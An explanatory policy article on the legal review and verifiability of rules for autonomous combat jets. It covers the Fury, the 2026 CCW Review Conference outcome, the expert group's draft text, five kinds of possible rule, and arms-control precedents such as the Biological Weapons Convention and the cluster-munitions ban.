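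The Lieber Institute's *Diverging Standards in the Legal Review of LAWS* (2025) examines how legal reviews would apply to Anduril's Fury. The jet's AIM-120 missile has already passed a legal review, but the software could change how and when the jet uses the missile, so the combination needs a new review. In an American review, officials, engineers and military lawyers study the design, the modelling data and the planned use. They ask whether any rule bans the weapon outright, whether forces can use it without breaking the law of war, and whether its safeguards keep foreseeable uses lawful.

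These reviews can lead a military to drop or restrict a weapon. In the 1990s, the US Army dropped a laser weapon designed for use against people after reviewers judged that it would cause unnecessary suffering. Reviewers also reportedly restricted a loitering munition, a drone that circles before diving onto its target, to open battlefields until its sensors could better distinguish lawful from unlawful targets.

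But Article 36 doesn't require a state to show its review to anyone, and most parties to the protocol don't review all new weapons systematically. The public is most likely to hear about a review when it stops a programme, so a review that approved a jet on weak evidence would probably stay secret.

Secret avionics also hinder legal review by allies. A European government that bought the Fury would have to reach its own legal judgement, even if the Americans had already approved the jet. Its lawyers would want to know how the software ranks threats, but American export controls and Anduril's trade secrets could stop them from finding out. The Lieber Institute suggests including the necessary disclosures in export licences and creating a joint review team within NATO. An ally could insist on such terms before buying, but a rival would have no such leverage because it would not be a customer.

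The same commentary shows how little an informed outsider can establish. It describes the Fury both as needing human authorisation for each engagement and as able to attack unless a supervisor vetoes it in time. A reviewer with access to the software could find out which of these arrangements the jet uses.

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 excludes AI systems that are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. According to the Act's preamble, national security remains the responsibility of member states, and international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The exclusion depends on purpose, so if a company sold the same route planner for combat jets and delivery drones, the exclusion wouldn't cover the drone version. A civil regulator might then learn something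 about the shared code, but not about the settings in the jet.

### What the 2026 conference agreed

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Its members began expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2016 they set up an expert group, open to all members, that works under temporary mandates. The members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

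The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and ran into the early hours of Saturday the 21st. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a detailed account and openly favors a treaty. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. By Friday night the majority was making concessions to keep Russia and the United States on board. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". By about two in the morning the text was weaker still, a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and neither was in the text by half past three.

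Under the final wording, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

This is a smaller change than either side's reaction suggests. Under the 2021 mandate (United Nations, 2022), the group already had to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Under the 2023 mandate (United Nations, 2025), it had to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument. States have gone from measures to elements to an actual instrument in five years without deciding whether it would bind them.

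According to Jurist, a legal news service, the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, arguing that the existing laws of war were written without automated targeting in mind. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Campaigners were harsher, with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute calling the outcome "an empty agreement".

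Support for a treaty is broad, though counts of it measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, listed more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft. During the conference, it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. For *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) interviewed diplomats from every UN regional group. They found that governments are weighing many more options than the public debate suggests, including codes of conduct and political statements.

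The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, matters because later negotiations will probably build on it. It covers any weapon system that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The word "can" seems to include a jet whose autonomous setting is switched off. A weapon still counts under the draft if an operator sets the parameters of the target. So a jet that a pilot had told to attack any aircraft of a certain type would be covered, whatever the US Air Force means by "pilot-defined parameters".

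The jet wouldn't be illegal just because the draft covers it. The draft bans the use of autonomous weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law, and calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the rest. It says states should provide this partly by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. In an uncrewed jet, most of those limits would be software settings that other states couldn't see.

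The draft relies on each state to conduct its own legal reviews and tests, and to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents. It provides for no inspections, no declarations to other states and no body that could investigate a complaint. States may exchange information about their review practices, but only voluntarily and subject to military and commercial secrecy.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Løvold calls the report heavily watered down. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new legal obligations, according to another UN transcript. The same governments are very unlikely to have added inspections at that stage.

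### Five kinds of rule

The conference did not decide what kind of instrument states will write. The main options differ greatly in how much they depend on secret software.

| Rule | What someone would observe | Who would observe it | How a cheater would respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on armed uncrewed aircraft | Aircraft with weapons but no cockpit | Satellites, inspectors, anyone who finds wreckage | Store the weapons separately, or put the autonomy in a jet with a cockpit |
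| Human control over each attack | Sealed records of attacks, and the attacks themselves | A treaty body or investigators, afterwards | Forge the records, or obey until a war starts |
| Limits on numbers, features or bases | Aircraft, weapon stations, locations | Satellites and inspectors | Hide aircraft, or move them in a crisis |
| Duties to test, review and keep records | Code, test results, legal reviews | Cleared auditors, testers and legislators at home | Relabel the weapon, waive the rule or restrict the reviewers |
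| Exchanges of information and incident notices | Declarations, compared with events that others witnessed | Other governments | Leave things out, or call an attack an accident |

A ban on all armed uncrewed aircraft is the easiest rule to check, as Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013, but it has become harder to define. The X-62 and the F-16 that DARPA fitted with an autonomy kit both have cockpits, but software can fly them. A state could keep a fleet of such jets, claim to have no uncrewed combat aircraft, and then fly them without pilots in a war. To close this loophole, the treaty would have to regulate the software in crewed fighters, and inspectors would again have to ask for secret code.

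Cruise missiles would also need their own definition because, like armed drones, they are uncrewed, fly on wings and carry weapons. Russia used this resemblance to argue that American armed drones violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-launched cruise missiles of certain ranges. The United States replied that drones, unlike cruise missiles, return from their missions.

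The political obstacles to regulation are greater than the technical ones, since several air forces are already buying or testing armed uncrewed jets, and cheaper armed drones are widely used in Ukraine.

*A duty of human control over each attack* comes closest to what most supporters of a treaty want, and it lets states keep their avionics secret. The recorders in the glass-box scheme would give investigators evidence to examine, but only after people might already have died. If states adopted the duty without recorders, outsiders would have to rely on wreckage, leaks and attacks that happened too fast for a human to have approved them. That would rarely be enough to prove a violation involving a combat jet.

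*Limits on numbers, features or bases* restrict the damage that a broken promise could do, but they don't address who is in control. Suppose a treaty allowed each side 100 uncrewed combat jets with room for two missiles each. If one side secretly switched off the approval requirement across its fleet, it could fire at most 200 missiles before the jets had to land and rearm. Inspectors could check both limits without opening a computer, although they would need access to hangars and would have to confirm that nobody could easily add more weapon stations.

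The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe is a good precedent. It limited each of the two Cold War alliances to 6,800 combat aircraft in the area it covered, and used declarations and inspections to check the totals. Such limits can end when a country stops implementing them, as Russia did in 2007 before leaving the treaty in 2023.

Limits on where aircraft may be based would be much weaker than limits on how many there are. A jet flying at 800 kilometres per hour crosses a 400-kilometre buffer zone in half an hour. The zone might make a surprise attack slightly harder, but it would give little warning of one.

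*Duties to test, review and keep records* allow the deepest inspection, because cleared national staff can read the code and talk to the engineers. Directive 3000.09 and the Senate draft contain such duties, and airworthiness bodies already do similar work for flight safety. Reviewers could catch a programme that misled its own government, or a contractor that left in a dangerous setting. The duties offer very little protection if the government itself wants to cheat, since it appoints the reviewers, can cut their staff and decides what to classify.

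A rival may still learn something from a country's legislative oversight. If a legislature publishes the rules, holds hearings and complains when officials ignore them, more people have to stay silent for the government to break the rules in secret. This gives rivals a reason to trust some governments more than others, but open countries would reveal more than closed ones and get little in return.

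*Exchanges of information and incident notices* would suit cases where both sides want to avoid an accidental war. For example, an operator who had lost contact with an armed jet near a border might want to warn the other side quickly. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set up something similar for the US and Soviet navies, whose officers met every year to discuss dangerous encounters. Each side could gain little by lying about an encounter, because the other navy had usually been there.

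This works less well for software. The other side can see that a jet crossed the border, but not whether the cause was a navigation fault, a bad order or a decision by the mission autonomy. A government could call a deliberate probe a malfunction, and the other side might be unable to disprove it. Even so, the notices would be easy to issue and wouldn't reveal much. The expert group's draft requires mechanisms for reporting incidents only within each state, not to other states.

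### Does a treaty need inspections?

Supporters of a treaty can point out that states often sign agreements that nobody checks. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their level of oversight. The largest of the four groups, nearly 40% of the agreements, had no oversight, not even a formal way for members to raise concerns. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

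The analysis came out of a two-day research event at Uppsala University in April 2026, so its figures are best treated as preliminary. They cover what the agreements provide for, not whether states obeyed them. An agreement without oversight may have survived because states complied, because none wanted the weapon, or because nobody checked for violations.

The ban on blinding lasers is the most obvious example, since it is also a CCW protocol. States adopted it in 1995 to prohibit lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It has no inspection regime, and no army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale. But the ban was easy to comply with, because armies had other ways to disable soldiers and could still use lasers for rangefinding and guiding bombs. A violation would also be fairly easy to recognise, because a doctor can see laser burns on a retina, whereas a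 pilot's injuries can't show whether a human approved the missile that hit the aircraft.

Cluster munitions are a harder test. Frustrated by vetoes in the CCW, a group of states negotiated a separate ban, which opened for signature in 2008. Their negotiations had a deadline, allowed voting and included campaigners. Tefera and colleagues count 111 states that joined and argue that the ban has made these weapons politically harder to use, even for countries outside it. They recommend the same route for autonomous weapons. However, the United States, Russia and China stayed out, Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions, and Lithuania left the convention in March 2025 because it feared a Russian attack. Unexploded bomblets also provide visible evidence of violations, which supports political pressure.

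The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 without an inspection regime, is the strongest warning against relying on a treaty that outsiders can't verify. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining. Weapons laboratories could pass for vaccine laboratories, much as a combat jet that attacks without human approval can look the same as one that needs it.

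A simple calculation helps to explain why some of these promises held better than others. Suppose that cheating brings a state a gain of G, and that it loses C if others find out, which happens with probability d. Ignoring everything else, cheating pays if

G > d × C

A penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter a state if the chance of discovery is 90%, but the penalty has to be 20 times the gain if the chance is 5%. Blinding lasers offered little gain and left evidence in the victims. Autonomous attack by a combat jet may offer a large gain, and the chance of discovery is low.

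The size of the gain depends mainly on the radio link. Suppose two jets fly towards each other, each at 300 metres per second. If one has to wait ten seconds for an operator's approval, they are six kilometres closer by the time it fires. That could be a serious disadvantage, but air-to-air missiles can reach several times as far, and the operator could often approve the shot earlier. If an enemy jams the link, a jet that needs approval can't fire at all. A state that expected heavy jamming would therefore have the strongest reason to cheat, or to assume that its opponent would.

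Governments are treating the gain as significant. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a US Autonomous Warfare Command to spread uncrewed and robotic weapons across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. The memo's goal is cheap uncrewed forces that can win "the cost exchange", meaning that combat losses cost the enemy more than they cost the United States. The plan doesn't require jets to fire without approval, but having fewer operators per aircraft would make these forces even cheaper.

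A treaty without inspections could still restrain states that take their legal obligations seriously. It would give their lawyers a clearer rule, discourage companies from selling forbidden features and give whistleblowers a specific violation to report. These effects depend on courts, a free press and officials who can object safely, so they would be strongest in the countries that other states have least reason to fear. American opponents of a treaty can reasonably complain that it would bind the United States more tightly than Russia or China.

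Dangerous weapons aren't automatically inspected, either. *Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues, from the same Uppsala event, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively they verify compliance. The 1991 START treaty scored highest, at about 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored about 19. The paper attributes the strongest regimes to political conditions, above all a rough balance between two states that could each demand access from the other. The scores are crude, since the Antarctic Treaty gets only about 17 even though it lets inspectors from its leading members visit any station at any time. But the political explanation fits the history of bomber and missile inspections, which two rivals designed for themselves.

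Miars and colleagues think reporting duties are more feasible for AI than deep access to systems. Tefera and colleagues are more hopeful about a treaty, but they say states need to act before autonomous weapons become too embedded in military planning for any government to accept limits on them. On the present timetable, the Autonomous Warfare Command will have been operating for about a year when the expert group in Geneva finishes its work.
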